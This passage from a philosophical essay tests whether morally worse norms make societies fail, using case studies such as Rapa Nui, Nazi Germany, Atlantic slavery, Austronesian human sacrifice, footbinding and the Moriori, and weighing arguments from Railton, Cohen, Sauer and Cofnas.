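and the fates of all 200 carry about 94 bits. If the societies differ over 2,000 norms, this comes to less than a twentieth of a bit for each norm. To settle whether a norm is harmful, starting from even odds, takes a whole bit. So a century of failures could settle at most 94 such questions, even if nothing except norms affected which societies failed.

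In practice the number would be far smaller. Weather, disease and luck account for much of what happens to societies, and the fates of neighbours are not independent. For example, Piedmont and Prussia absorbed many Italian and German states within about a dozen years in the mid-nineteenth century.

Even a norm that does great damage can go undetected. Suppose that half of the 200 societies hold a norm that raises their chance of failing in a century from 8 per cent to 12. On average, 12 of the 100 societies with the norm will fail, compared with 8 of the 100 without it. But luck typically moves each count by about three in either direction, so in roughly one century in five, the societies with the norm will do no worse than the others. The difference would become clear over many centuries, but only if the norm and the conditions stayed the same.

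A defender of the argument can reply that there are many signs of how well a society is doing before it fails. Its economy grows or stagnates, people move in or leave, and its subjects revolt or stay quiet. Over a century, 200 societies produce 20,000 yearly growth figures but only 200 outcomes of survival or failure. A ruler whose subjects are leaving can learn that something is wrong before the society collapses.

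This is a good reply, and one of Gwern's examples supports it. The AI company DeepMind trained a population of 30 programs to play a video game in which teams capture each other's flags. Each program learned quickly from the points it earned during a match, while a slower process replaced the programs that lost with altered copies of those that won. The points carried far more information than the final result, but they could mislead, since a program might earn many points on its own while neglecting its team and losing the match.

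Growth can mislead in a similar way when it comes from looting a neighbour or finding silver. The 20,000 figures are also less informative than they look, because a society that is rich one year is usually still rich the next. And since a growth figure doesn't show what caused the growth, learning about a norm from it requires comparing places that differ in that norm but are otherwise much alike. Such comparisons are sometimes possible, and they can show that a norm slows growth even if no society collapses.

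### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui (Easter Island) used to be a standard example of a society that destroyed itself. In the version Diamond made famous, the islanders cut down their forest to support a population of about 15,000 and a culture that carved giant statues. Famine, war and cannibalism followed, and in the 1600s the population crashed and the carving stopped. European visitors in the 1700s estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000, which would be 10 to 20 per cent of the supposed peak.

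Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues tested this account in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), using DNA from 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum. These people lived after the supposed crash and very probably before the slave raids of the 1860s. A population crash leaves traces in the DNA of later generations, because the descendants of a few survivors share many stretches of DNA inherited from the same ancestors.

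The researchers simulated many possible histories of the island and compared the DNA each would have produced with the real DNA. Histories in which only 10 to 50 per cent of the population survived the 1600s did not fit. The best match was a small population that grew steadily from the island's settlement until the 1860s. This is strong evidence against the catastrophe in the story, but weaker evidence against a mild decline. The DNA does not show whether the islanders harmed their environment. The forest did disappear, probably because of both the settlers and the rats they brought with them.

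If there was no crash, the islanders' statues and use of wood can't have caused one. The disaster that did happen came from outside. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population, and a smallpox outbreak then left an estimated 110 people alive. Someone who knew only that the Rapanui had once been numerous and later almost died out might easily conclude that they had lived badly. Moreno-Mayar, quoted in the University of Copenhagen's (2024) announcement of the results, believes the idea of ecological suicide was part of a colonial narrative about "supposedly primitive people". Whether or not that explains the story's popularity, people more readily believe that customs ruined a society if they already disapprove of those customs.

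### Nazi Germany

Nazi Germany was clearly defeated and its norms were clearly wicked, but it is less clear that the norms caused the defeat.

At least one of Nazi Germany's norms did measurable harm. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish scientists, and others it disliked, from German universities. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compared the effect of these dismissals on scientific output with that of wartime bombing. Losing 10 per cent of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output ordinarily varies), and the reduction lasted. Losing 10 per cent of buildings and equipment reduced it by only 0.05 standard deviations, temporarily. Waldinger could isolate the effect of the dismissals because politics, not research quality, determined which departments suffered most. Their effect on the war would be much harder to isolate, because the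 war happened only once.

The balance of resources is a strong rival explanation for Germany's defeat. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) reports that the combined output of the Allied great powers was 2.4 times that of the Axis powers before the war, twice as much in 1941 and 3.3 times as much by 1944. Between 1942 and 1944 the Allies built about five tanks for every Axis tank and at least five combat aircraft for every two built by the Axis. Given this disadvantage, Germany might well have lost even if it had kept all its scientists. Some of those it drove out helped to build the atomic bomb, but Germany surrendered two months before the first test.

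Still, the balance of resources resulted partly from German choices. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declared war on the United States that December. A government that did not believe in racial conquest might have done neither. Conquest also brought in less than the Axis governments had hoped. Harrison found that incomes fell wherever the Axis powers conquered and that resources there became harder to extract. The belief in conquest therefore probably did more to bring about the defeat than the expulsion of scientists.

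The Allied victory was also far from certain. Harrison writes that until 1942 Germany and Japan used surprise, speed and military skill to inflict overwhelming defeats on economically stronger opponents, and at times they seemed close to complete success. The Allies' economic advantage had by then shrunk to 1.1 to 1, based on the pre-war output of the territories each side held and excluding China. If the Axis had won, its norms would have been just as wrong, but they would have spread over much of the world.

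Defeat alone did not remove the Nazis' norms. The occupying powers judged those norms to be wrong and set out to reform them, banning the Nazi party, repealing its race laws and putting its surviving leaders on trial. The victors also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which had sent millions of its own people to labour camps. After the war it imposed one-party rule, backed by secret police, on much of eastern Europe.

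## Whether injustice makes societies unstable

When a society collapses, it is rarely clear which norm was at fault, so defenders of premise 3, that morally worse norms make societies do worse, need a general reason to expect it. The most promising reason is that people harmed by a norm may work badly, run away, revolt or side with an invader. A society that gives many of its people cause to do so has a weakness that a fairer rival lacks.

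### Railton's mechanism

The philosopher Peter Railton developed this idea in *Moral Realism* (1986), starting with how a single person learns what is good for him. Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill without knowing why. He craves something familiar, so he drinks milk, and feels worse. Later he happens to drink several bottles of 7-Up and feels better. After a few more trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill and no longer likes milk. He never works out what was wrong with him, but his wants have moved closer to his interests, meaning roughly what he would want for himself if he knew all the relevant facts.

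Railton thinks something similar can happen to a whole society. On his account, a norm is morally right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they had full information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. If a norm gives one group's interests much less weight than other people's, members of that group live worse than they need to, and some become discontented. They lose morale, obey the authorities less readily and may eventually riot or strike. The group and its allies then press for the group's interests to count for more. When they win concessions, the society's norms move a little closer to weighing everyone's interests equally.

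Railton argues that an unjust norm can destabilize a society even if nobody at first believes the norm is unjust. He imagines a society that all its members consider just, although it neglects the interests of some of them. Morale and authority may decline before anyone's opinion changes, and that decline helps explain why opinions later change. He compares this to a roof that collapses under heavy snow. A builder may explain the collapse by saying that the rafters should have been thicker, and the explanation holds whether or not the owner ever thought about the rafters.

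Protesters may change a social order without meaning to. Railton draws on historians who found that long-suffering groups often rise up only when someone threatens a customary right. These groups demand the old arrangement back, and in the process help create a new one that gives them more. His examples of successful pressure include rebellions against feudal estates and movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining. Such pressure can work without elections, since discontented groups have won concessions in very hierarchical societies too.

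Protest can also be more informative than collapse, since tenants who refuse to pay a particular rent make it fairly clear what they object to.

However, Railton mostly describes reform under pressure within one society. If the concessions come in time, the norm disappears and no rival gains anything. Premise 3 also requires that the discontent weaken a society relative to its competitors, and Railton doesn't claim that it generally does. He writes that a society which neglects some people's interests may fail to develop their abilities, but may also extract more labour from them at less cost. The conditions of production would then determine whether it does better or worse economically than a fairer society.

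### When the victims cannot press their case

Railton names several things that can block the mechanism. The rulers may be so repressive that nobody dares to act. The victims may have grown up knowing so little of other ways to live that they don't want what would be good for them, and so feel no frustration. They may also be too weak or too scattered to organise. The pressure can return when repression weakens, when the victims gain new resources or experiences, or when people discover that change is possible.

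A hypothetical example shows why these obstacles matter so much. Suppose a class of landowners holds 300 forced workers, each of whom produces 60 units a year more than his keep costs, or 18,000 in total. Guards cost 3,000, and the landowners would receive 6,000 in rent if the workers were free. Forced labour therefore earns the landowners an extra 9,000 a year, before counting the risk of revolt. If a revolt would cost them 200,000, they gain from forced labour as long as the chance of one stays below 4.5 per cent a year.

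The workers' suffering affects this calculation only by making revolt more likely, guards more expensive or work less productive. If the landowners treat them twice as badly and none of those things changes, the norm is just as secure as before. A new garrison makes the norm more secure by lowering the chance of revolt, but the norm remains just as unjust.

Some groups can hardly press for their own interests. Railton mentions children and future generations, who depend on other people coming to treat their interests as their own. He therefore predicts only an uneven long-run trend towards including groups capable of some mobilisation, and says that one could expect the opposite trend in other circumstances.

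Railton also expects the mechanism to work best for rules against aggression, theft and broken promises, because almost everyone can be a victim of these and can retaliate. The same holds between societies, which can threaten or obstruct each other, and he notes that people accept prohibitions on aggression more widely than principles of redistribution. He expects the mechanism to work badly where power is very unequal. His examples are slavery, caste, authoritarian government and the subordination of women, which include many of the wrongs people would most want corrected.

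The subordination of women also shows that even a very large group can find it hard to mobilise. Women were about half of every society that denied them property, education or a vote, but they were scattered among households, and many depended economically on the men whose privileges they would have had to challenge.

### Cohen and Luco on the end of slavery

Slavery is the case that philosophers have argued about most. In *The arc of the moral universe*, Joshua Cohen (1997) argued that the injustice of slavery helps explain its end. Philosophers call this a moral explanation, which *Moral Explanations* defines as one with moral terms in the explaining phrase.

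According to Michael Blake's (2012) review of Cohen's collected essays, *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, the argument is that slavery was unjust because it conflicted with the slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity. This conflict also made slavery hard to maintain, because it provoked damaging resistance by the slaves and moral opposition to the practice. Premise 3 requires only the causal claim that whatever made slavery unjust also made it fragile. One could object that hunger, whippings and broken families explain the resistance without any appeal to injustice, but that is a separate dispute about moral facts.

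Cohen's two routes have different implications for premise 3. Resistance by slaves could put a slave society at a disadvantage against societies with free workers. Moral opposition leads to deliberate reform, so if slavery ended mainly that way, its end is weak evidence that selection between societies removes the wrongs people overlook.

Andrés Luco developed explanations of this kind further in *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress* (2019), arguing that moral facts, which he takes to be facts about the natural world, are a plausible cause of some moral progress, including the abolition of slavery and the rise of democracy and gender equality. This could be true without supporting premise 3 much, because each example is a case in which an injustice diminished. To learn whether injustice generally makes institutions fragile, one would also have to count the unjust institutions that lasted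 and compare them with the just institutions that failed.

Blake doubts that injustice and instability are strongly connected. People can convince themselves in many ways that an unjust institution is just, and he thinks that knowing an institution is unjust may be almost no help in predicting whether it will survive. His example is income inequality in the United States, which he considers unjust but which many poorer Americans vote to preserve. For readers who think this inequality is fair, another example is hereditary caste in India, which has lasted for many centuries and which a great deal of religious teaching has justified.

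### Copying, joining and staying

In Sauer's theory, people put pressure on norms through their choices as well as their revolts. Each generation passes on only some of its norms, and he thinks the filters that select them are "morally non-neutral". Norms have a competitive advantage if they solve a problem of cooperation, make people better off and let more people treat each other better. Those with no emotional appeal, no power behind them and no promise of protection tend to drop out.

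People could give a norm this advantage through their choices about which society to copy, which to join and whether to stay. If they prefer societies that serve human interests, their values become part of the selection pressure. Families who move to a better-run country for a better life can help spread its norms without intending to, much as the merchants in Adam Smith's account of the invisible hand can benefit the public while pursuing their own profit. Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology* (2018), study the psychology that such a process would need. They try to explain social change by the mental mechanisms with which people acquire norms and pass them on.

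The United States before its Civil War offers some evidence that injustice makes societies unstable. The great majority of European immigrants settled in the free states, and by 1861 the Union had about 22 million people. The Confederacy had about 9 million, of whom about 3.5 million were slaves. Its larger population helped the Union win the war and end slavery. But immigrants also went north because ships landed there and northern cities had jobs, so dislike of slavery explains only part of the difference in population.

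The history of the slave codes suggests instead that unjust laws can spread. In 1661 the English colony of Barbados, which had grown rich on sugar, passed a comprehensive law on how masters could hold and punish slaves. Jamaica adopted much of it in 1664, and South Carolina drew on it in the 1690s. Colonists copied this law from a successful neighbour, much as medieval towns had copied Magdeburg's. The law served the colonists who copied it, while the slaves had no say and couldn't leave. Before 1820, about three Africans crossed the Atlantic for every European, so most of the people who joined these societies had no choice.

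Norms therefore have an advantage when they serve the people who choose them. Slavery had rich and powerful backers, so Sauer's point about norms that benefit nobody doesn't apply to it.

Sauer also argues that societies improve in a coherent direction. He writes that they don't adopt norms against discrimination while opposing democracy. The early United States doesn't fit this claim well. Between 1790 and 1860, its states extended the vote to nearly all white men, while the number of slaves grew from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million. North Carolina and Pennsylvania took the vote away from free black men in the 1830s. Sauer allows for episodes of regress and for societies that get stuck on a bad path, and slavery eventually ended. But democracy for white men and slavery expanded together for seventy years in a growing and increasingly powerful country.

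Sauer's theory is also in tension with Railton's. Sauer holds that cultural learning depends on obedience, conformity and deference, because people must carry on useful practices whose purpose they don't understand. Those habits can also lead people to tolerate a norm that harms them, while Railton's mechanism works only if people refuse to tolerate such norms.

### Three and a half centuries of resistance

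European and American traders carried slaves across the Atlantic from the early sixteenth century until the 1860s. They loaded about 12.5 million Africans onto their ships, and nearly 2 million of them died on the way. Slavery itself continued in the United States until 1865, in Cuba until 1886 and in Brazil until 1888.

The slave trade lasted for more than three centuries even though slaves resisted it. In *The Costs of Coercion* (2001), the historians Stephen Behrendt, David Eltis and David Richardson argued that this resistance made the trade substantially more expensive. Slaves revolted on perhaps one voyage in ten, and captains hired extra crew and carried extra weapons to guard against revolts. The higher costs reduced the number of people traders shipped. So injustice did make the slave trade more expensive, as premise 3 predicts, but the trade remained profitable enough to continue.

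The clearest success of resistance came in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti. Its half a million slaves outnumbered the white colonists by more than ten to one. After the French Revolution, the colony's rulers fought among themselves, and in 1791 the slaves rose. They and their allies defeated French, Spanish and British forces, and Haiti declared independence in 1804. This is very close to what Railton describes, because a large group with the most serious kind of grievance acted when the means of repressing it had weakened.

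Saint-Domingue, a slave society that had been the world's leading sugar exporter, fell because of how it treated its people. The main beneficiary was another slave society, Cuba, whose planters filled much of the gap in the sugar market by importing hundreds of thousands of additional slaves. Planters elsewhere had learned from Haiti that slaves could win, but many responded with stricter control.

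In Jamaica, up to 60,000 slaves joined an uprising at Christmas 1831. Troops suppressed it within weeks, and the authorities executed more than 300 people. Reports of the uprising and the reprisals strengthened the antislavery campaign in Britain, and in 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. The slaves' resistance mattered here too, but largely because it influenced a legislature in London.

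### Whether slavery still paid

If slavery had become unprofitable by the time governments abolished it, competition might have removed it anyway. The best-known defence of roughly this view is *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), by the historian Eric Williams. Williams argued that profits from the slave trade and sugar helped finance Britain's industrial revolution. He thought the British sugar islands declined after American independence, and that British manufacturers, who wanted free trade, came to resent the protection given to the planters' sugar. In his account, humanitarian campaigners could then succeed because powerful economic interests no longer opposed them.

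Seymour Drescher, a historian at the University of Pittsburgh, disputed this account in *Econocide* (1977). He found that the islands' share of British overseas trade had not declined in the years before Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Britain had also just acquired new territory suitable for sugar. He argued that the slave system remained valuable until at least 1815 and that Parliament damaged a thriving business. His evidence is strongest for the 1807 ban. By 1833, when Parliament voted to free the slaves, many planters were in debt and sugar prices had fallen, so Williams's explanation is more plausible for emancipation.

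Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that slavery in the American South was thriving on the eve of the Civil War. They calculated that southern slave farms produced about 35 per cent more than northern family farms from the same quantities of land, labour and equipment, and found that income per head had grown faster in the South than in the North between 1840 and 1860. Critics, including the economists Paul David and Gavin Wright, objected that the productivity figures came from a year with an exceptional cotton crop and strong demand, and that they undercounted slaves' work. But the critics generally agreed that slavery was profitable for the owners.

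The disagreement about efficiency matters for premise 3. Fogel later attributed much of the difference to gang labour, in which overseers forced groups of slaves to work at a pace that free farmers wouldn't accept. If he is right, the measured efficiency came partly from cruelty. Fogel and Engerman counted land, equipment and labour as inputs, but not exhaustion or fear, so a farm that imposed more of either would look no less efficient.

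Slave prices provide separate evidence, because someone who bought a young slave paid for decades of future labour. Those prices rose steeply in the 1850s, so buyers evidently didn't expect slavery to collapse on its own.

Slavery could be profitable for owners and still weaken their society. The South had fewer factories, railways and schools than the North, and planters who put their wealth into slaves had less to invest in anything else. These weaknesses proved serious once war came. A defender of premise 3 can reasonably say that slavery made the South rich in cotton but left it short of much of what a state needs to win a long war. It is harder to argue that the South would have had to give up slavery if nobody had fought it.

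The sugar market provides another test, because free and slave labour competed most directly there. After Britain freed its slaves, many left the plantations, and Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half. From 1846 Parliament gradually removed the higher duties that had kept foreign slave-grown sugar out of Britain. Cuban and Brazilian planters promptly sold more in Britain, where customers bought a good deal of their sugar because it was cheap.

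### What suppression cost Britain

Britain also paid to end other countries' slave trade. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, which adds up to more than a full year's national income. The total includes lost business and higher sugar prices as well as naval patrols. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign.

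The cost to Britain is hard to reconcile with the idea that abolition spread because it gave the country an advantage. Britain remained rich and powerful even while bearing that cost. Kaufmann and Pape traced the policy mainly to religious campaigners, whose supporters in Parliament sometimes held the balance of power between the larger parties.

Other explanations also give economic competition a small part. The historian Christopher Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the American Revolution turned slavery into a test of national virtue. British and American writers accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing slavery became a way to prove one's own side right. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah explained abolition in *The Honor Code* (2010) by a change in what people considered honourable. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books mentioned this idea to people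 and reported that they were highly sceptical. On either account, someone had to regard slavery as shameful before abolition could begin, whereas selection between societies should be able to end slavery even if nobody thought it shameful.

### Why the slave societies lost

Slavery ended for different reasons in different societies. In Saint-Domingue the slaves themselves destroyed it, while in the British Caribbean a distant Parliament ended it over the planters' objections. Parliament also voted the planters £20 million in compensation and gave the slaves nothing.

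In the United States, slavery ended because the South lost a war against a stronger opponent. Injustice contributed to the defeat because hundreds of thousands of slaves fled to the Union's lines. About 180,000 black soldiers fought on the Union side, most of them former slaves. A country whose workers will join an invader has a military weakness. But southerners had held slaves for two centuries by then, and the weakness became decisive only when a large hostile army was close enough for slaves to reach.

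In Brazil, the same forces acted decades apart. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and the Brazilian government, which had barely enforced its own ban on the slave trade until then, ended it within a few years. Slavery itself lasted until 1888. By then slaves were leaving the plantations in large numbers, and army officers had asked the government not to make them hunt runaways.

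These cases suggest that hostile outside powers did more to end Atlantic slavery than inefficiency did. Injustice helped to turn those powers against slavery and gave them allies among the slaves. Premise 3 is therefore partly right about slavery. The weakness it predicts was real, but exploiting it usually took a strong opponent that was hostile to slavery.

The strongest state could have been on the other side. Britain had been the leading slave-trading nation for much of the eighteenth century, and its navy had protected the trade it later suppressed. Abolition was to some extent a hitchhiking norm, because Britain's power had other sources. France, Britain's main rival, had abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802 and it continued there until 1848.

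Blake adds that an institution can disappear in name while much of what made it wrong continues. After federal troops withdrew from the American South in 1877, white governments restored many features of slavery under the segregation laws known as Jim Crow. They took the vote from most black citizens, and sheriffs leased convicts, most of them black, to mines and plantations. Black southerners had strong reasons for discontent, but lynching, poverty and the loss of the vote made acting on it very dangerous. The civil rights movement won back their lost rights in law nearly ninety years after the troops withdrew.

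## Cruel norms that helped societies survive

Slavery weakened the societies that practised it, at least when a strong enemy came close enough to take advantage. But premise 3 is about wrong norms in general, and it has many apparent exceptions. Some wrong norms seem to have helped the societies that held them, and others caused great suffering but had little effect on those societies' strength. Some peoples also lost their land partly because they kept to a norm that most readers would admire. If wrong norms of some recognisable kind regularly do well, premise 3 gives no reason to expect norms of that kind to disappear.

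### Human sacrifice in the Pacific

Human sacrifice is a useful test because few people now doubt that it was wrong. Joseph Watts and his colleagues (2016) studied it in 93 traditional Austronesian cultures. The ancestors of these peoples sailed from Taiwan and eventually settled islands as far apart as Madagascar and Rapa Nui. In *Why did early human societies practice violent human sacrifice*, an article for The Conversation, Watts explains that occasions for sacrifice included the death of a chief, a new canoe, an epidemic and a broken taboo. Chiefs and priests usually ordered the killing, and the victims were often slaves. In Hawaii, a person who broke a major taboo could have a slave killed in his place if he could afford one.

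Human sacrifice was most common where class divisions were strictest. According to *The Dark Side of Religion* (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, 2016), 5 of the 20 most egalitarian cultures practised it (25 per cent), compared with 17 of the 46 with moderate class divisions (37 per cent) and 18 of the 27 with the strictest (67 per cent).

These figures don't show whether sacrifice led to hierarchy or the reverse. They may also exaggerate the evidence, because two neighbouring peoples who inherited sacrifice from the same ancestors represent only one case of its adoption. Watts, Sheehan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Pulotu*, a paper on their database of Austronesian religions, that researchers can use a family tree of languages to correct for shared ancestry and model how customs changed over time.

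Languages that split recently share more basic vocabulary, so a tree of languages roughly shows how the peoples who spoke them split. The team knew which of the 93 cultures had practised sacrifice and how strict their class divisions were. They used a computer to work back along the tree and estimate which of these traits the ancestral cultures had, and how often each trait had appeared or vanished. Nobody knows the exact tree, so the team used a sample of 4,200 possible trees. If sacrifice had no effect on hierarchy, cultures with and without it should have gained and lost class divisions at similar rates.

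Human sacrifice tended to come before strict class systems, and cultures that practised it had a lower estimated rate of becoming egalitarian again. Watts thinks sacrifice helped the elite because it terrified everyone else and gave punishment the authority of the gods.

The statistical support for this is modest. The statistician Christian Robert, who blogs as Xi'an (2016), in *reversible chain[saw] massacre*, noted that one of the main tests gave a Bayes factor of 3.78. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, here a link between sacrifice and hierarchy against no link. Read as a plain ratio, 3.78 would move someone from even odds to a probability of about 79 per cent. Robert called it "not overwhelming" and thought the models too simple to settle such a large question. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich also doubted that the evolution of languages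 is a good guide to the evolution of behaviour, according to Quartz's *Was a modern, unjust society built on the bones of human sacrifice?*

Even if Watts's team is right, its finding concerns hierarchy within a society. Sacrifice could have kept chiefs in power while leaving their people weaker than their neighbours. The finding is a counterexample to premise 3 only if hierarchical societies also tended to beat egalitarian ones. Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models and large databases to study history, thinks they did. In a blog post quoted in Safranski's *Turchin on Human Sacrifice and Society*, he argues that war favoured societies that could bring many warriors to battle and organise them under a chain of command.

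The finding is a more direct problem for Railton's mechanism, in which people who suffer under a norm eventually push back. On Watts's account, the rulers used the cruelty to keep people from pushing back.

### Generosity at home and hostility abroad

War may also favour a virtue and a vice together. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the economists Choi and Bowles (2007) built a model in which each person is either generous or selfish towards their own group, and either tolerant or hostile towards other groups.

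Generosity and hostility both disadvantage the individual. A generous person contributes 0.01 to a common fund and gets back less than 0.001 from that contribution. Selfish members of the group contribute nothing and get the same share. A hostile person misses the gains from peaceful dealings with outsiders. Without war, selection would keep both traits rare.

The simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults, and in every generation each group meets another. The probability that a meeting is hostile is one minus the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant people. If 90 per cent of each group is tolerant, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and if 30 per cent is, it is 0.91. Only people who are both generous and hostile fight, because selfish people won't risk death for the group. The chance that a hostile meeting turns into a war equals the difference between the groups' shares of fighters,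 since evenly matched groups avoid fighting.

Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other are fighters. A hostile meeting then leads to war one time in five. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, half of the survivors in the weaker group die, and the winners' children replace them.

Over many generations, the simulated population is usually either peaceful or warlike. When it is peaceful, most people are tolerant and selfish. When it is warlike, about two-thirds of people are generous and hostile, three-quarters of meetings are hostile, and war kills 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate of war deaths in early human societies that is more than three times as high, so their result does not depend on implausibly deadly wars. The population can shift from peace to war in fewer than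 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and sometimes shifts back.

Most readers would probably say that the best people in the model are those who are generous to their own group and tolerant of others. Such people are rare in peacetime because their selfish neighbours have more children, and rare in wartime because groups with more fighters kill them and take their land. The groups that win wars are better than their rivals in being more generous to their own members, but worse in being less tolerant of outsiders. The Turkana's norms about raiding combine generosity and intolerance in much the same way.

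The model is about genes, however, and Choi and Bowles write that there is no evidence that the genes they imagine exist, and that teaching can easily redirect or override hostility to outsiders. The model also leaves out another way generosity can spread, which is that generous groups grow faster and send out more emigrants. Including this might help people who are both generous and tolerant become more common. In the model, hostility becomes less common as groups get larger or more people migrate between them, so it is a poor guide to how often modern states will fight.

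### What held communes together

Some rules that keep a group together have little to do with right and wrong. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis, an anthropologist, and Eric Bressler examined 83 nineteenth-century American communes. A commune fails if too many members enjoy its food and shelter without doing their share of the work. Sosis and Bressler counted the sacrifices each commune demanded, such as giving up meat or tobacco, dressing in a certain way or avoiding outsiders.

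Religious communes that made more of these demands lasted longer. One explanation is that people who aren't committed to a group refuse to make such sacrifices, so shirkers stay away. But secular communes that demanded more did not last longer, so sacrifice alone can't explain the pattern. Survival could also partly explain the number of demands, since a commune that lasts longer has more time to add rules.

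If the demands did help, they did so whether or not the beliefs behind them were true. The Harmony Society practised celibacy and lasted for about a century. The Oneida Community thought exclusive marriage selfish, treated all its adult men and women as married to one another, and lasted for more than thirty years. Many other communes at the time failed within a few years. The two groups can't both have been right about how everyone should live, yet both outlasted most of their rivals. Their members could also leave, which made conditions unusually favourable for competition to weed out bad norms.

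### Footbinding

A norm can also cause enormous suffering without weakening a society enough for competition to remove it. For centuries, Chinese mothers bound the feet of their young daughters, bending the toes under the sole and often breaking bones. Binding caused years of pain and lasting disability. The custom was established by the end of the Song dynasty in 1279 and remained common until about 1900. China was one of the largest and richest countries in the world for most of that time.

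Footbinding survived even conquest by a people who did not practice it. The Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644 and went on to rule all of China, did not bind their daughters' feet. They banned the practice among their Chinese subjects in the 1660s but withdrew the ban within a few years.

Footbinding then ended quickly. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and practically zero by 1919.

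Mackie uses the way families arranged marriages to explain why footbinding lasted so long and then ended suddenly. Suppose that 100 families in a district have sons, and all of them insist on a bride with bound feet. Parents who don't bind their daughter's feet then can't find her a husband. That prospect is enough to sustain the custom without any other punishment, even if every family privately hates it. Now suppose that 20 of the families publicly promise not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A girl with natural feet can now marry into one of those 20 families, so other parents can join without ruining their daughters' prospects. Reformers organised associations of families who made this promise from the 1870s, and on a large scale from the 1890s.

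Footbinding therefore ended mainly through deliberate, coordinated reform in a country that survived. Competition between societies may still have played a part, because some reformers wanted China to be more like the countries that had beaten it. Japan defeated China in 1895, and in 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that footbinding made the country weak and a laughing stock among foreigners. But footbinding had been cruel for centuries by then, and there is little reason to think its cruelty contributed much to the defeat.

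Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer a rival explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), based on interviews with elderly women from Chinese villages. They argue that footbinding kept girls sitting still to do work such as spinning and weaving, and that it declined when cheap factory cloth made this work unprofitable. If they are right, footbinding was useful to the families that practised it, and foreign competition helped to end it by making the girls' labour less valuable. A society with an equally cruel norm but no spinning work would not have faced the same pressure to change.

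In *De-Moralization as Emancipation* (2017), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell discuss invalid moral norms that forbid things people are entitled to do, such as having sex before marriage or lending money at interest. They argue that biological and cultural evolution can both produce and preserve such norms, so a norm's long history does not show that it is justified.

The examples differ in how much they affect a society's ability to compete. A ban on interest makes it harder to finance trade, which gives merchants a reason to evade it and rulers a reason to relax it. A ban on sex between men can ruin lives without noticeably reducing a country's income or the size of its army. If competition removes only norms that have a large effect on a society's strength, it may remove the first ban and leave the second in place indefinitely.

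### The Moriori

Some peoples suffer because they follow an admirable norm. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, followed a law against killing that they traced to an ancestor named Nunuku. In 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived with guns and began to claim the land. The historian Michael King recounts in *Moriori* (1989) that the Moriori held a council. Younger men wanted to fight, since the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers, but the elders held that Nunuku's law was sacred, and the council chose peace. The invaders then killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. Violence, disease and slavery reduced the Moriori population from about 1,700 in 1835 to about 100 by the early 1860s.

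The Moriori might have lost even if they had fought, because they had no guns and little experience of war. Some readers will also think the elders were mistaken, since killing in self-defence is permissible. But few would say the invaders' norms were better. Nunuku's law had probably served the Moriori well on small islands, where a long feud could have destroyed everyone, and it became a fatal disadvantage only when armed outsiders came. The law also survived the defeat, and Moriori descendants still honour it.

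Cases as clear as this are rare. On a much larger scale, farmers and herders displaced foragers across most of the world, and many of these foragers had been more equal than the people who replaced them. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) writes that every nomadic hunter-gatherer society anthropologists have described has an ideology of extreme equality, at least among men. These bands can also be harsh. He cites a survey by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm that found records of executions in 24 of 50 such bands, for offences such as bullying, theft and refusing to share meat. The farmers' more unequal norms spread with them, but farmers also had a large advantage in numbers, so their expansion doesn't show that equality was a weakness.

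Cofnas attributes the difference between equal and unequal societies to who has the power to impose norms. In a forager band, most of the men can unite against anyone who tries to dominate them. He gives the example of Cephu, an Mbuti hunter in central Africa who secretly moved his net ahead of the others to catch more animals. The band confronted him, threatened to expel him and took all his meat. In settled societies that store food, a few people can control the supply, and Cofnas writes that such societies use morality to enforce despotism instead.

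Rulers can change norms quickly. In 1492 Isabella and Ferdinand ordered the Jews of Spain to convert, leave or die. More than two-thirds of those who had not already converted became Catholics, at least in name. Cofnas objects that standard models of cultural evolution, in which individuals decide whom to copy, leave out this kind of coercion. He makes a similar objection to the laboratory game with fines, because in real life people rarely get to choose who may punish them.

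Power also affects which norms one society copies from another. Cofnas describes how the senior men of the Irakia Awa, in New Guinea, decided that their village would adopt the pig-rearing practices of the Fore, a more prosperous people. When some young men later wanted to give up pigs, the elders refused to discuss it. Raising pigs is a harmless practice, but colonists copied the Barbados slave code in much the same way.

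Like Railton, Cofnas accepts that norms that frustrate many people are less stable, because they are more likely to provoke resistance. This tendency does little to protect victims who are small children and whose own parents enforce the norm, as with footbinding.

### Whether cruelty loses in the long run

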